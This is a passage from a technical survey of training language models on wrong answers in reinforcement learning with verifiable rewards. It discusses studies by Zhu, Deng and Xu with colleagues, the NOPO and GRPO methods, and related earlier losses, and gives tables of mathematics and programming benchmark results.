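Verifiable rewards make it easy to study separately what a model learns from right answers and what it learns from wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct attempts and another only from wrong ones. They measured the share of test problems that each version solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

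| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

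Penalising wrong answers alone gave almost the full gain at the first attempt without reducing what the model could solve within 256 attempts. The AIME competition has only 30 problems, so 53.3% and 50.0% differ by a single problem. The MATH results are more reliable, and there training on right answers alone lowered the model's score at 256 attempts by nearly 6 points.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradient. Raising the probability of a token in a correct answer lowers that of every other token, including those that begin other correct solutions. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer mostly raises that of the other likely tokens, as with unlikelihood, so the model keeps its range of plausible continuations. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the next token, stayed close to the original model's. However, *Not All Entropy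 Is Equal* (2026) points out that the same change in entropy can come from removing errors or from losing correct solutions. Counting the problems solved in many attempts is a better test than entropy alone.

Like CRINGE, this kind of training depends on the model already having good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. Penalising wrong answers brought its score on MATH to 94.0%, but the model had already scored 94.5% before this training when thinking was switched on. The penalty seems to have brought out an ability the model already had, which rewarding right answers alone failed to do.

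### When good tokens share the penalty

GRPO gives every token of a solution the same advantage, so the Saint Bernard problem returns in much longer replies. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that in a derivation of 3,000 tokens, "Let" and "=" get as much credit or blame as the decisive step. The paper focuses on positions where the two most likely tokens have similar probabilities.

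In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how much penalising wrong answers suppresses right ones. For each mathematics problem, they collected eight answers, some right and some wrong, applied one GRPO update and measured how much more likely the right answers became. Then they restored the model and repeated the update without penalising the wrong answers. For many problems, the likelihood of the right answers rose several times as much without the penalty. With the penalty, some right answers became less likely than before the update.

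The worst cases were wrong answers that were nearly right. One problem asked how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer followed the right steps but left out 29, so it got eight instead of nine. The penalty applied to the words "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

Deng and colleagues' remedy is to compare the model's internal representations of tokens in wrong and right answers, and to reduce the penalty on tokens where it would make the right answers less likely. In the single-update test, this raised the right answers' likelihood more than reducing the penalty on the same number of random tokens did. The CUT experiments with written complaints lacked this random-token control.

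The gains in accuracy are less certain.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 31.4% |
| GRPO without penalties | 39.8% | n/a |
| GRPO | 41.1% | 33.9% |
| GRPO with selected tokens spared | 41.9% | 36.3% |

*Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.*

Most of the 0.8-point gain on the smaller model comes from solving one more AIME problem. On the larger model, the entire gain comes from solving five more problems on a 40-problem test, while scores on two of the bigger benchmarks fell. But removing the penalties altogether also lowered the average, so even untargeted penalties seem to help overall here.

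The two studies are compatible. The factor 1 − p protects tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, but a word like "odd" may come at a position where several continuations are possible, so it may not be protected. The model's outputs stay varied when its errors differ clearly from its good answers, but when the two overlap, the penalty lowers the probability of both.

### Reliable rejections and unreliable approvals

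Users' thumbs-downs are often wrong, but automatic checks tend to err by accepting bad outputs. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that between 21% and 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its own mathematics answers, 96% of those it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted.

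Their method, NOPO, therefore trains only on rejected answers, using a loss from research on unlearning:

loss = (2 / β) × log(1 + exp(β × (log P − log P_ref)))

This is the CRINGE formula, except that it compares a reply's probability with the same reply's probability under the reference model rather than with an alternative's. The weight on log P is 2 × sigmoid(β × (log P − log P_ref)), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the reply becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. NOPO multiplies this weight by the share of the 16 answers to the same problem that passed the check, so there is no update if none passed.

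That last choice is debatable. GRPO also learns nothing from groups where every answer is wrong, and *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) treats this as wasted computation. With 16 answers per problem, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% at the end. Xu, He and colleagues, however, argue that such groups don't show where the probability taken from wrong answers should go. In their ablation, the version that also trained on all-wrong groups did worse on programming problems from other benchmarks.

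| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Small weight on accepted answers | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

*Share of CodeContests programming problems solved by the 4-billion-parameter model.*

NOPO solved far more problems than GRPO or the original model when given many attempts, but with a single attempt it barely improved on the original and scored 10 points below GRPO. It therefore suits a developer who can test hundreds of candidate programs better than a chatbot, whose user usually sees only one reply. Zhu and colleagues found that penalties alone almost matched GRPO at the first attempt, so the benefit for a single reply varies between tasks and methods.

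NOPO also needs a check that catches most errors. In ten comparisons it came second only once, on mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model, where the model's own checking caught just 9% of wrong answers. It would be a poor choice for raw thumbs-down feedback because it relies on rejections being correct.

### What remains of the earlier methods

Of the ideas in these losses, the limited penalty has lasted best. KTO, NOPO and the clipping in PPO and GRPO all limit how strongly training pushes down bad outputs, though in different ways from unlikelihood. Training on the model's own mistakes, which Welleck and colleagues did for repetition in 2019, is now standard in reinforcement learning. The repeated rounds that Adolphs and colleagues used for CRINGE are also standard, but the model now generates new answers every few updates instead of once or twice.

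Unlikelihood training is still used in specialised roles. For example, Mu and colleagues use it to prepare models for reinforcement learning, and CUT uses it to penalise tokens that a written complaint singles out. Clear uses of the CRINGE loss under its own name are hard to find after BlenderBot 3x and the pairwise version, both from 2023, although DPO is also based on comparing a bad output with an alternative. Director has no obvious direct successor among chatbots, but value heads for reinforcement learning and tools that estimate translation quality still use its central idea, an extra output layer that scores every possible next token.
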